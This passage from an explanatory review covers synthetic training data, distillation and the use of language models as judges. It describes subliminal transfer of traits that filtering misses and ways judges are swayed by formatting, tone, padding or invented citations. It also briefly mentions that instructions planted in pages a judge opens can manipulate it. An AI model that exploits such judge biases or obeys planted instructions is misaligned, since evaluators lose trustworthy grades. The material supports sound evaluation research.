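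The kind of generated text mattered, however. Kang and colleagues also had a model write textbook chapters from keywords instead of rephrasing a source document. Training on these chapters alone, or on a mixture with two-thirds textbooks, gave notably higher error than training on web pages alone. A mixture with one-third textbooks eventually beat web pages alone. A rephrased page retains much of the variety of its human source, but a model writing from a keyword has to supply most of the content itself.

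*It's All Training* (2026) goes further and trains models entirely on generated text, based mostly on about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. Its 600-million-parameter model beat two models trained on natural text with the same compute by 16 to 17 percentage points on multiple-choice tests. But it did poorly on tests that reward broad knowledge of the web, as expected, because its sources leave out so much of the web.

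On balance, the evidence suggests that generated text will not make future models useless if developers keep human data and select what they add. Schaeffer and colleagues largely agree, but they expect models to lose some rare content and are unsure how much. Most of the instruction datasets described so far involve only one round of training, so the generator's existing gaps probably matter more for them than gaps that build up over repeated rounds.

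### Style without ability

A student can also learn to write like its generator without learning what the generator knows. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data from ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated the students' answers as competitive with ChatGPT's, but tests of specific abilities showed that the students had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the data didn't cover well. Starting from a more capable pretrained model improved the students more than collecting more imitation data did.

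A student would be expected to learn ChatGPT's style more reliably than its facts, because almost every answer in the training data has the same confident tone and tidy layout, while any particular fact may appear only once or not at all. Alpaca fits this pattern. Human raters scored it nearly even with its teacher, but it made more false statements. A model judge may also favor a familiar style, especially if the student learned from that judge or a related model, a problem known as preference leakage.

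Two years later, distillation produced students that were much better at solving problems. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reported that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's output solved 55.5% of the problems in a difficult American mathematics competition, compared with 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Style alone cannot explain this result, because each problem has a single numerical answer.

The most important difference is probably that the 2025 students were trained on reasoning traces rather than ordinary chat answers, which give the result and perhaps a short explanation. A trace includes the intermediate steps, with failed attempts and the checks that expose them, and the student can use the same steps on new problems. The 2025 students also started from stronger pretrained models, and their training data concentrated on subjects close to those in the tests. Gudibande and colleagues' results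 suggest that both of these help even without reasoning traces.

*It's All Training* isolates the effect of the traces in a different setting by training a 600-million-parameter model twice on the same questions and answers, once with reasoning traces and once without. Removing the traces left multiple-choice accuracy almost unchanged, at 41.8% instead of 42.2%, but lowered accuracy on open-ended questions from 24.3% to 22.0%. Nearly all of the loss came from drops of 9.1 points on TruthfulQA and 10.0 points on a test of nuclear science, while recall of facts barely changed.

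The model was small and learned from compressed traces during pretraining, so the effects may differ in size when distilling from a model like R1. But the pattern fits the DS2-Instruct results, where generated data improved Qwen's mathematics and logic far more than its medical knowledge. Traces seem to teach a student to use knowledge it already has, and the imitation critique still applies to facts that the data doesn't contain.

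The form of the examples can also teach a bad habit. If every question in a dataset has a confident answer, a student learns to always give one, even about things it has never encountered. *It's All Training* therefore made 20% of its questions unanswerable, absurd or ambiguous, with a refusal, a correction or a cautious reply as the right response.

### Traits that filtering does not remove

A student may even acquire a preference from data that has no apparent connection with it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a model in its prompt that it loved owls, then had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every response that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers and trained a copy of the original model on the rest, without the owl prompt. The GPT-4.1 nano model named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training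 and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Training on numbers from a model without the owl prompt did not have this effect, which rules out the number task itself as the cause.

Xie and Hu's review reports that the effect also occurred when the generator wrote code or reasoning traces, but not when the generator and student came from different base models. This suggests that the signal depends on how a particular set of parameters produces numbers. If the numbers contained a hidden message about owls that any model could read, a student built on a different base model should have picked it up too.

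Cloud and colleagues offer a theorem that explains why shared parameters could matter. Suppose that both models start with parameters θ₀, and that a small change a gives the generator its trait. For any input, the generator's output then differs from the original model's by approximately Ja, where J is a matrix that describes how the output responds to small changes in the parameters. Now train the student to match the generator's output on that input. With squared error and a small step size η, the student's parameters change by

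b = ηJᵀJa

and the overlap between the two changes is

a · b = η‖Ja‖² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the generator, whatever the input is about. Training the student to match the generator's outputs on numbers can therefore also bring its answers about animals closer to the generator's. If the student starts from different parameters, it has a different J, and the argument no longer holds.

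The theorem covers one very small step, and it assumes that the student trains on the generator's full output probabilities. In the owl experiment, the student trained only on sampled numbers, and the trait came from a prompt rather than a change in parameters. The theorem helps explain the result but doesn't predict how strong the effect will be.

The effect may be fragile in practice. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open models, using 10,000 number sequences for each animal. LoRA is a common way to save memory by training a small add-on to the model's parameters instead of the parameters themselves. The add-on's rank sets how complex it can be. The effect was weak at very low and very high ranks, strongest in between, and absent when they trained all the parameters.

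The inherited preference also depended on the system prompt. One Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training under Qwen's default system prompt on numbers from a generator with a preference for wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers with the same prompt, but in only 12.9% with an empty prompt. Most of the effect came from the add-on's activity at one word in the prompt, "Qwen".

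This is good evidence that a preference for an animal won't reliably spread through every distilled model. It is less reassuring about fine-tuning in general, because many developers use LoRA and keep the same system prompt in training and use. The original results for OpenAI's models also remain partly unexplained, since OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. The risk should be greatest when a model trains on its own output, as in Self-Instruct, because the generator and student then share a base model.

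Better filters would have to find the tokens that carry the trait. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) describes earlier work by Schrodi and colleagues on "divergence tokens", the positions where generators with different preferences would choose different next tokens. Training only on these tokens preserved the effect, and leaving them out weakened it. The 2026 paper also reports that in responses from an owl-loving generator, five tokens accounted for an average of 67% of the measurable difference between that generator and a neutral one.

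Divergence tokens needn't look suspicious. *Imprinting* (2026) compares two versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, one that avoids harm and one that accepts it. Divergence tokens made up about 2% of positions. In the harm-avoiding model's responses, they were concentrated among function words, such as "the" and "of", and neither model's divergence tokens formed an obvious safety vocabulary. A filter that searches for harmful words would miss most of them. Comparing generators with different inclinations can locate them, but a developer would first have to know which trait to look for.

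## How does a prompted model grade another model's output?

A general-purpose model can grade another model's output if someone writes a prompt that asks for a grade and a program that extracts the grade from the reply. GPT-4, for example, compared Humpback and WizardLM with other models this way. The details of the prompt and the program affect the result, sometimes by more than the difference between the models being graded.

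### What goes into the prompt

Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs-as-Judges*, a survey, list four inputs to a judge: the type of evaluation, the criteria, the material to be judged and, optionally, a reference answer. The prompt usually also sets a strict format for the reply. This invented prompt asks for a grade for one answer:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Task | You will see a customer's question and an assistant's reply. Rate how helpful the reply is. |
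| Criteria | 5: correct and complete. 3: correct, but leaves out a step the customer needs. 1: wrong, or off the subject. Give no credit for length. |
| Material | Question: How do I descale my kettle? Reply: Fill it with equal parts water and white vinegar, boil it, and leave it for an hour. |
| Answer format | Explain your rating in one sentence, then give a whole number from 1 to 5 in double square brackets. |

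A good judge would give this reply a 3 because it leaves out emptying and rinsing the kettle. The brackets let the program find the rating even if the explanation contains other numbers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) used the same brackets in the prompts that made this kind of grading popular.

Grading prompts work better when they describe what each score means. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that two judges, GPT-4o and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, needed both score descriptions and reference answers to match human ratings well. A model can also write part of the prompt. In *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023), the judge first turns the criteria into a list of steps, such as identifying an article's main points and checking whether a summary covers them in a logical order. The steps helped only slightly,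 raising GPT-4's rank correlation with human ratings of summaries from 0.500 to 0.514, where 1 means identical rankings.

### Comparing, scoring and checking against a reference

With the kettle prompt, the judge scores a single answer. A judge can also compare two answers and pick the better one or declare a tie. Comparison suits open-ended work such as essays, where two answers may both deserve a 4 although one is clearly better. Comparing every pair of n models takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons per question, which grows quickly. Ten models need 45 comparisons but only ten separate scores, and 20 models need 190. Many benchmarks reduce the number by comparing every model with the same opponent, as Li and colleagues did when they tested Humpback against text-davinci-003.

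Single scores are more practical than comparisons when there are many models to grade or only one answer. Zheng and colleagues warn that single scores can miss small differences and are likely to shift more than comparisons if the judge model changes. The two formats can also contradict each other. Li, Dong and colleagues point out that a judge may give one answer a 5 and another a 4, then choose the second when comparing the two.

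Comparing two answers also takes a more capable judge than scoring each one separately. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested four judges on pairs of answers where people had already chosen the better one. On one benchmark, GPT-4o chose correctly 90.5% of the time when it compared the answers directly and 88.0% when it scored them separately. Smaller models often did better with separate scores. A compromise is to show the judge both answers and ask it to score each, which brought the smaller models' results much closer to those from separate scoring, or above them.

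When a question has a right answer, the prompt can include it. Zheng and colleagues show why this matters with a school math problem about the total price of some books. GPT-4 correctly answered $280 when it solved the problem alone. When it judged two answers, $115 and $295, it listed the correct subtotals of $100, $90 and $90, incorrectly added them up to $295, and judged the second answer correct. A language model's next token depends on everything already in the prompt, including any wrong answers it contains.

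They then tested three prompts on ten mathematics questions, with GPT-4 judging each pair of answers in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 trials with the ordinary prompt, in 6 when it was instructed to solve the problem first, and in 3 when the prompt included a reference answer. GPT-4 had written the references itself, without seeing the other answers, so most of the improvement came from solving the problems without the wrong answers in view. This method takes little extra work, but it can't help with problems the judge can't solve.

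Current judges do very well when they have a verified reference. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten recent models decide whether answers to 600 very difficult exam questions were correct, using 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort. Average accuracy was 96.5%. This figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers treated the judges' verdict as the truth wherever at least 90% of the combinations agreed, including 429 questions on which all 60 agreed and were therefore all counted as correct.

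### From a verdict to a score

The simplest way to get a number from a judge is to use the score it writes. Liu, Iter and colleagues found that this produces many ties, because on some tasks a judge gives nearly everything the same score, such as 3 out of 5, and because judges usually write whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals.

Their solution uses the probability that the model gives each permitted score before it writes one. G-Eval multiplies each score by its probability and adds up the results:

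expected score = Σ s × p(s)

Suppose that a judge gives the scores 1 to 5 the probabilities 0.02, 0.08, 0.20, 0.50 and 0.20. The expected score is

1 × 0.02 + 2 × 0.08 + 3 × 0.20 + 4 × 0.50 + 5 × 0.20 = 3.78

A second answer with probabilities of 0.02, 0.08, 0.10, 0.50 and 0.30 has an expected score of 3.98. The judge would most likely write "4" for both answers, but the second has a slightly higher expected score.

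These slight preferences are often right. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that expected scores did better than the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o graded answers separately on a nine-point scale, its most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs. In 72% of those ties, people preferred the answer with the higher expected score, compared with 50% expected by chance.

Some providers don't reveal token probabilities, so for GPT-4, Liu, Iter and colleagues sampled the score 20 times and used the average. This costs far more and gives only an estimate. For the first answer above, this average would have a standard error of about 0.2, as large as the difference between the two answers' scores.

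An expected score still discards information about how the judge's probability is spread across the possible scores. An answer that is certain to get a 3 and one that is equally likely to get a 1 or a 5 both have an expected score of 3. The method is still in use. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), for example, applies it on a scale from 0 to 100 to measure how harmful a model's responses are.

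### From comparisons to a ranking

With two models, the win rate is enough. With more, a common choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each model a rating r, and the probability that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Two models with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning. If A's rating is 0.5 higher than B's, A's chance of winning is 1/(1 + 0.607), or about 62%. A program finds the ratings that make the judge's verdicts most probable. Only differences between ratings matter, so one model's rating can be fixed at zero. The Elo ratings used in chess follow the same curve on a different scale, where a gap of 0.5 becomes about 87 points.

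The rating model can predict the results of comparisons that were never run. If A is rated 0.5 above B, and B is rated 0.5 above C, then A should beat C about 73% of the time. This saves many calls to the judge, but it assumes that preferences are consistent. Li, Dong and colleagues note that a judge may prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C. In an extreme case, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 62% of the time. All three then get the same rating, and the rating model wrongly predicts that every match is even. Ratings also reproduce any bias in the verdicts, such as a preference for long answers, unless the analyst corrects for it.

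### Procedural choices and their costs

Most judges are influenced by which of two answers comes first, so careful evaluators have the judge compare each pair in both orders, which doubles the number of judgments. Zheng and colleagues count a win only if the same answer wins both times, and otherwise record a tie. Wang, Zhang and Choi instead average the judge's probabilities, which keeps more information. If the judge gives A a 90% chance of being better in one order and 45% in the other, the first method records a tie, while the average of 67.5% favours A. Judging each pair once, in random order, avoids the extra judgments and works for a win rate over many questions, but it leaves each verdict unreliable.

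The evidence on reasoning before the verdict is mixed. Reasoning first clearly helped GPT-4 with mathematics in 2023. But in Wang, Zhang and Choi's experiments with expected scores, judges that scored answers without first explaining themselves did better in 30 of 40 cases. Once a judge has written an explanation, its score tends to follow from that text, and the probabilities of other scores shrink. For GPT-4o, explaining first cut the average spread of the scores by more than half. Expected scores then have little advantage over the written score.

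Newer models reason at length before they reply, but longer reasoning seems to add little to simple checks. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that reducing reasoning from medium to low changed neither their judges' accuracy nor the kind of errors they made. Those judges all had the correct answer, so they had little to work out. Reasoning is probably worth the extra computation when the judge has to solve a problem itself, and much less so when the prompt supplies a reference or detailed criteria.

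Combining several judges can improve grading, but giving them equal weight doesn't always work. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite a 2024 study by Verga and colleagues in which a panel of smaller, varied models matched human ratings better than one large judge, at a lower cost. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) pooled the score probabilities of six small models on ten combinations of dataset and scale. With equal weights, the pool's average rank correlation with human scores was 0.304, lower than the 0.341 from using the best single judge for each combination. Their method, which learns how much weight to give each judge on each example, reached 0.383. Its lead over the best single judge was not statistically significant on these ten combinations, but it was when they added six more. The best single judge is a hard standard to beat, since an evaluator wouldn't know in advance which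 one it was. But learning the weights requires human labels, and a panel is partly meant to reduce the need for them.

The scale costs nothing to change, and nobody has found one that is always best:

| Study | Scales compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* | 0–5, 0–10, 0–100 | 0–5 agreed best with people overall, and 0–10 worst |
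| Vaugrante and Hagendorff | 1–7, −3 to 3, 0–1, 0–100 | 0–1 and 0–100 were slightly more accurate |
| Liu, James and colleagues | 1–3, 1–5, 1–7, 1–10, 1–100 | Each was best for at least one of 30 pairings of model and dataset |

Li, Zhao and colleagues allowed fractions on every scale, so their result concerns the range of numbers, not how finely a judge can grade. The particular numbers used also seem to affect ratings. On the scale from −3 to 3, judges rated sentences as more toxic than people did, probably because 0 suggests "neutral" when it is meant as the midpoint between harmless and extremely toxic. The practical answer is to try a few scales on a small set of human-labelled examples and then use only one, since scores from different scales may not be comparable.

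The choice of judge model was the largest source of variation on every task in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study. They measured leniency as the share of a judge's mistakes in which it accepted a wrong answer. Switching models changed this share by up to 56 percentage points, and detailed prompts lowered it by 29 points, while accuracy barely changed. Two judges with the same accuracy can therefore give the same model noticeably different scores.

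### Judges trained for the purpose

A commercial judge can change or disappear without notice, and using one means sending the data to its provider. Some researchers therefore train smaller judges that they can run themselves. For *JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023), GPT-4 scored pairs of answers to 100,000 questions and explained its scores, at a cost of about $4,000. The researchers then trained models with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters on these verdicts, which makes JudgeLM another case of distillation. Without this training, the 13-billion-parameter model failed to produce a pair of scores in a usable format for 77% of the questions.

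The researchers also used the training data to address problems that others handle in the prompt. They added copies of examples with the two answers swapped, so that an answer's position would not predict its score. In a small test, the share of verdicts that stayed the same after a swap rose from 73% to 79% with this change. A judge trained without reference answers agreed with GPT-4 less often when it was given them than when it wasn't, apparently because the format was unfamiliar. Training on a mixture of examples with and without references solved this.

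JudgeLM writes its scores before its explanation, so users can skip the explanation. Without explanations, the smallest version judges 5,000 pairs in 3 minutes on eight graphics processors, compared with 50 minutes with them. But an explanation written after a score cannot have influenced the score, and may not give the real reason for it.

The largest version of JudgeLM agreed with GPT-4 on 89% of pairs. Zhu and colleagues compare figures like this with the 82% agreement between people in Zheng and colleagues' study, but JudgeLM was trained on GPT-4's judgments, so agreeing with GPT-4 is a different and easier target. Their test on another team's human-labelled data is more informative. In that test, JudgeLM agreed with people 75% of the time and GPT-4 agreed with them 66% of the time.

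Prometheus, another family of open judges, is designed to grade against a rubric that the user supplies. In tests by Wang, Zhang and Choi, the 7-billion-parameter Prometheus 2 had no clear advantage over a general-purpose Llama model of similar size. With separate expected scores, the two were almost equal on one benchmark, at 81.6% and 81.5%, and Prometheus was behind on the other, at 75.2% to Llama's 79.3%. The tests didn't use detailed rubrics, so they didn't cover the kind of grading Prometheus is best suited to. Before choosing a specialised judge, it's still worth checking whether a newer general model does just as well.

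### Grading with a rubric

A rubric replaces one broad judgement with many narrow ones. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians to write more than 48,000 criteria for HealthBench, a 2025 benchmark of 5,000 conversations about health. A judge model receives the conversation and one criterion at a time, and checks only whether the response meets that criterion. Grading a single response may take 10 to 20 calls to the judge.

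*HealthBench* in Inspect Evals, a public collection of evaluation code, is an independent version of the test. It illustrates the scoring with a woman who has diabetes and is afraid of needles, and whose doctor wants to start her on insulin.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Explains why doctors prescribe insulin | 5 |
| Explains how to monitor safety | 7 |
| Addresses the fear of needles | 6 |
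| Recommends consulting a professional about the dose | 4 |
| Invents clinical information | −8 |
| Gives an overly technical explanation | −2 |

The score is the total points for all criteria met, divided by the total positive points available, which is 22 here. A response that meets the first four criteria and avoids the last two scores 22/22, or 1. If the same response ignored the fear of needles and invented a clinical detail, it would score (5 + 7 + 4 − 8)/22, or 0.36. A very bad response can score below zero, but the average for a whole test can't.

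This makes it easy to see why a response lost points, and developers increasingly use such scores as training rewards too. But people still choose the points, and the scores still depend on which model is the judge. *MeditronFO* (2026), a project on medical language models, replaced the original judge, GPT-4.1, with Google's Gemma-4-31B. The new judge was more lenient on criteria written for a single conversation and stricter on 34 general criteria that apply to many conversations. No single adjustment could make the two sets of scores comparable, so the project compared models only when the same judge had graded them.

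Such differences can be large. In Inspect Evals' rerun of HealthBench's hardest conversations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.205 with GPT-4o mini as the judge, compared with 0.02 in OpenAI's paper. The rerun covered only 250 of the 1,000 conversations, but its standard error was about 0.02, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

### Judges that gather evidence

Even a perfect judge can't tell from a transcript alone whether an agent that reported booking a flight actually did so, because the evidence is in the airline's database. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "agent-as-a-judge" for judges that carry out checks before they decide and use what they find. A judge might run a program, open the files an agent claims to have edited, or look up the current recommended dose of a drug. It can use each result to choose what to check next. Having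 several models vote does not count unless they check different things or respond to one another's findings.

You and colleagues examined the tools in 34 such judges and found that most involved running code or searching for information. They also compared judges with and without these extra checks on three sets of paired answers. These are some of the results, as percentages:

| Judge | Method | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
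|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIR-Judge-8B | Runs code | 89.1 | 83.7 | 66.7 |
| Agentic Reward Model | Adds checks of correctness | 87.6 | 64.9 | 51.9 |
| VerifiAgent | Chooses a tool for each problem | 68.9 | 60.4 | 45.5 |
| Think-RM-7B | Reasoning only | 86.0 | 73.9 | 64.6 |
| RM-R1-Distill-7B | Reasoning only | 80.1 | 72.4 | 67.7 |

TIR-Judge did best on two of the three benchmarks, but the other judges with extra checks mostly did worse than models that only reasoned. The underlying models differ, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the tools. Tools are also least needed on benchmarks like these, because a judge can usually decide between two fixed texts by reading them carefully. You and colleagues call for new benchmarks in which the judge has to find evidence that isn't in the prompt.

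Every extra check takes time and can go wrong. A search may return a weak source, or the judge may misread a test result and reach a wrong verdict that looks well supported. Tool access also creates a security risk, since a web page or file the judge opens may contain instructions meant to manipulate it. You et al. therefore recommend limiting what these judges are allowed to do, and passing a case to a person when the automated checks can't settle it safely.

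## How far do model judges agree with people, and where do they err?

In the best-known test of model judges, from 2023, GPT-4 agreed with people on more than 80% of comparisons, about as often as people agreed with one another. That figure leaves out ties, and many of the comparisons were easy. Judges have improved a great deal since then, and some of their errors have changed direction.

### The MT-Bench study

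Zheng and colleagues wrote the 80 questions of MT-Bench by hand, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, mathematics and coding. Each question has a follow-up; for example, a model that has written a travel blog post about Hawaii must then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models, ranging from GPT-4 to an untuned LLaMA, answered the questions. GPT-4 judged pairs of answers, and so did 58 people, mostly graduate students, who cast about 3,000 votes.

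A second set of votes came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask two anonymous models the same question and choose the better answer. Zheng and colleagues sampled 3,000 of the roughly 30,000 votes cast in the site's first month.

They define agreement as the probability that two randomly chosen judges give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. The result depends heavily on what happens to ties, as these figures for the first answers on MT-Bench show:

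| Votes counted | Expected by chance | GPT-4 and a person | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| All votes, including ties | 33% | 66% | 63% |
| Only pairs where neither side declared a tie | 50% | 85% | 81% |

GPT-4's verdict also counted as a tie if it changed when the two answers swapped places. The second row leaves out about 36% of the comparisons between GPT-4 and people, probably the hardest ones. The 85% therefore means that when GPT-4 and a person both have a clear preference, they usually prefer the same answer.

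Leaving out ties raises agreement scores most for inconsistent judges. On the Chatbot Arena votes, Claude-v1 agreed with people 84% of the time when ties were excluded, close to GPT-4's 87%. With ties included, agreement was 53% for Claude-v1 and 64% for GPT-4. Removing ties and contradictory verdicts left fewer than half of Claude-v1's comparisons.

When a person's vote on MT-Bench differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed that person GPT-4's explanation. People called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. GPT-4 may have noticed things people had missed, or its fluent explanations may have persuaded them. Showing people equally fluent arguments for the opposite verdict would have helped distinguish these two possibilities.

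### Why agreement is a weak test

It may seem odd that GPT-4 agreed with people more often than they agreed with one another, but noise in the human votes can produce this result. Suppose that every pair has a better answer and that each person picks it 90% of the time, independently of everyone else. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

If people are each right 90% of the time, a perfect judge would agree with each of them 90% of the time, and a judge that is right 94% of the time would agree with them 85% of the time. The measured figures are close to these. Two people agreed 81% of the time, and a person agreed with the majority vote 90% of the time, which Zheng and colleagues treat as the upper limit for GPT-4. This suggests that GPT-4 was slightly more reliable than the average participant, but the calculation assumes that errors are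 independent. If GPT-4 and the participants both overrate long answers, they will agree more often without being right more often.

Easy comparisons also raise the agreement rate. GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when the two models were closely matched, and nearly 100% of the time when they were far apart in quality. A developer comparing two versions of the same model can expect agreement closer to 70%, compared with 50% from guessing.

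On some material, human judgments are too inconsistent to be a good standard for model judges. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, asked 33 students to judge 720 pairs of responses from an Anthropic dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. Two students judging the same pair gave the same verdict (first, second or neither) only 59% of the time. The students also scored each response separately, and their scores implied the same preference as their own direct comparison only 60% of the time.

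A common recommendation is to report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 judges on the MT-Bench votes. The judges agreed with people on 79% to 85% of comparisons, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the difference to chance, which can't be the whole explanation. If agreement is 85% and chance agreement is one third, then

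κ = (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.78

A kappa of 0.48 corresponds to about 65% agreement, close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found with ties included. Most of the gap probably comes from ties, which Norman and colleagues exclude from the percentage and apparently include in kappa. Their advice to report kappa is still good, but readers also need to know how many comparisons the percentage excludes.

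Model judges also agree with one another more than people do, so a second model judge adds less evidence than a second person would. On the Chatbot Arena votes, GPT-4 agreed with GPT-3.5 94% of the time and with Claude-v1 95% of the time, excluding ties. Dsouza and Kovatchev measured the preferences of small models by checking which response was more predictable to each model. Kappa was mostly above 0.8 between models, compared with 0.40 between students, and the models mostly disagreed on different response pairs than the students did. Some of these comparisons paired a tuned model with its untuned original, and those would be expected to agree.

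The pattern also appears in much newer judges. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) compared ordinary model judges with typed decision models, a much cheaper kind of judge that returns a probability for each permitted verdict without writing any text. When the researchers changed prompts in ways that should not affect the verdict, the two kinds of judge tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.95, so a panel of model judges can agree unanimously on a wrong verdict.

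Getting the same verdict from one judge several times is even weaker evidence. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) tested two small judges, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, by having each score 300 responses three times from 0 to 100. Llama gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of responses and Qwen for 92.3%. But their scores correlated only weakly with the average of nine human ratings, at 0.275 and 0.340 respectively, and Llama's were 23 points too high on average. Both judges are old, and the responses came from a tiny GPT-2 model, so current judges would probably do better. Still, any judge will tend to repeat its mistakes when run again on the same prompt.

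### Position

To test whether the order of the answers matters, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and showed judges the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. Claude-v1 chose whichever answer came first 75% of the time. Its consistency rose to 56.2% when the researchers renamed the assistants, so the label "Assistant A" was part of the reason.

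This test was hard because two answers from the same model are often about equally good. When GPT-4 compared GPT-3.5 with the much weaker LLaMA-13B, it was consistent 98.8% of the time. It was also far more consistent on mathematics and coding questions (86%) than on the humanities (36%). An answer's position seems to affect the verdict most when the judge has few other grounds for choosing.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, April 2026), a comparison of ways to reduce bias, calls position bias negligible in five judges from 2024 and 2025. But it bases this conclusion on pairs of identical answers, which are too easy a test. Judges from 2023 also declared ties on identical answers, and were still badly biased when the answers differed.

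Lukassen and colleagues provide better evidence. They used answers of different quality and counted how many more verdicts changed after a swap than after resending the same prompt. The difference was at most 6 verdicts in 100 for five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. For two older judges, it was 37 in 100 (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and 21 in 100 (GPT-4o).

Cheaper judges still show position bias. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Qwen 3 8B favoured one position in about 69% of comparisons, although it gave almost identical verdicts when they repeated the same prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured one position in about 62%. All eight typed decision models were also biased. Swapping the order changed up to 24% of a model's verdicts, even with an instruction in the prompt to ignore the order. Running each comparison in both orders is therefore worth the extra cost with such judges.

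### Length, formatting and tone

To test whether model judges prefer longer answers, Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 rephrase every item and put the rephrased list in front of the original, so a list of five items became a list of ten with no new information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases (91.3%), while GPT-4 preferred it in two (8.7%).

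Judges no longer share a single preference about length. Soumik made answers nearly three times longer without making them better, so that a good judge should declare a tie. Another test presented the same content as plain prose and in markdown, a simple way of adding headings, bullet points and bold text. The scores below are the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted answer minus the share for the other one:

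| Judge | Preference for length | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Claude's preference for brevity is not well established, because it rests on a difference of six verdicts across 50 pairs. None of the judges simply rewarded the shorter or longer answer. When Soumik cut answers off partway, all five chose the complete version at least 88% of the time.

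The preference for formatting was larger and more consistent. It might be reasonable if formatting made the answers easier to read, so two people judged 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while every model judge except GPT-4o chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. The sample is small, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a model could gain a noticeable advantage from bullet points alone.

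By October 2026, padding had become a disadvantage. When Lukassen and colleagues padded the better of two answers, all five 2026 judges switched to the other answer often enough to count as biased, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padding. Whether the newer judges are wrong to do this is debatable. The prompt included an instruction to ignore length, but padding also makes an answer less clear, and clarity was part of what separated the better answers from the worse ones. Comparisons alone cannot show whether a judge is reacting to length or to a difference in quality that comes with it. Either way, a fixed length penalty designed for 2023 judges could make a current judge's scores worse.

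Emotional tone had the strongest effect on typed decision models. GPT-4-Turbo rewrote answers to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, and when the better answer was the emotional one, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. Tone also affected ordinary judges, and those from 2026 were no less sensitive to it than those from 2024. In one example, an answer about decimals laments that the result "ruthlessly reveals the cruelty of reality". Many people would also mark that down, and Lukassen and colleagues had no human verdicts on the rewritten answers to compare with.

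Decision models had the same difficulty with citations. They chose the better answer in 66% of the original pairs, but in only 41% after the researchers added an invented citation to that answer. Ordinary 2026 judges were also biased on this test. Some of the citations were implausible, so the judges may have been right to distrust them.

### Judging what the model cannot solve or see

When GPT-4 graded mathematics in 2023, telling it to solve the problem first helped less than giving it a reference answer, partly because it sometimes copied from the answers it was grading. One problem was to count the integers that satisfy |x + 5| < 10. GPT-4 found the correct answer, 19, when it solved the problem alone. As a judge, it copied the working of an answer that had miscounted them as 20, then marked the correct answer wrong.

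To measure this kind of failure, Tan, Zhuang and Montgomery (2024), in *JudgeBench*, built pairs from difficult questions in which one answer is objectively correct and the other is not. Many strong models of the time, including GPT-4o, did only slightly better than guessing. Norman and colleagues ran newer judges on 350 of these pairs in spring 2026:

| Judge | Agreement with people on MT-Bench, without ties | Correct on JudgeBench |
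|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 66.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.0% | 75.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 81.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 95.6% |
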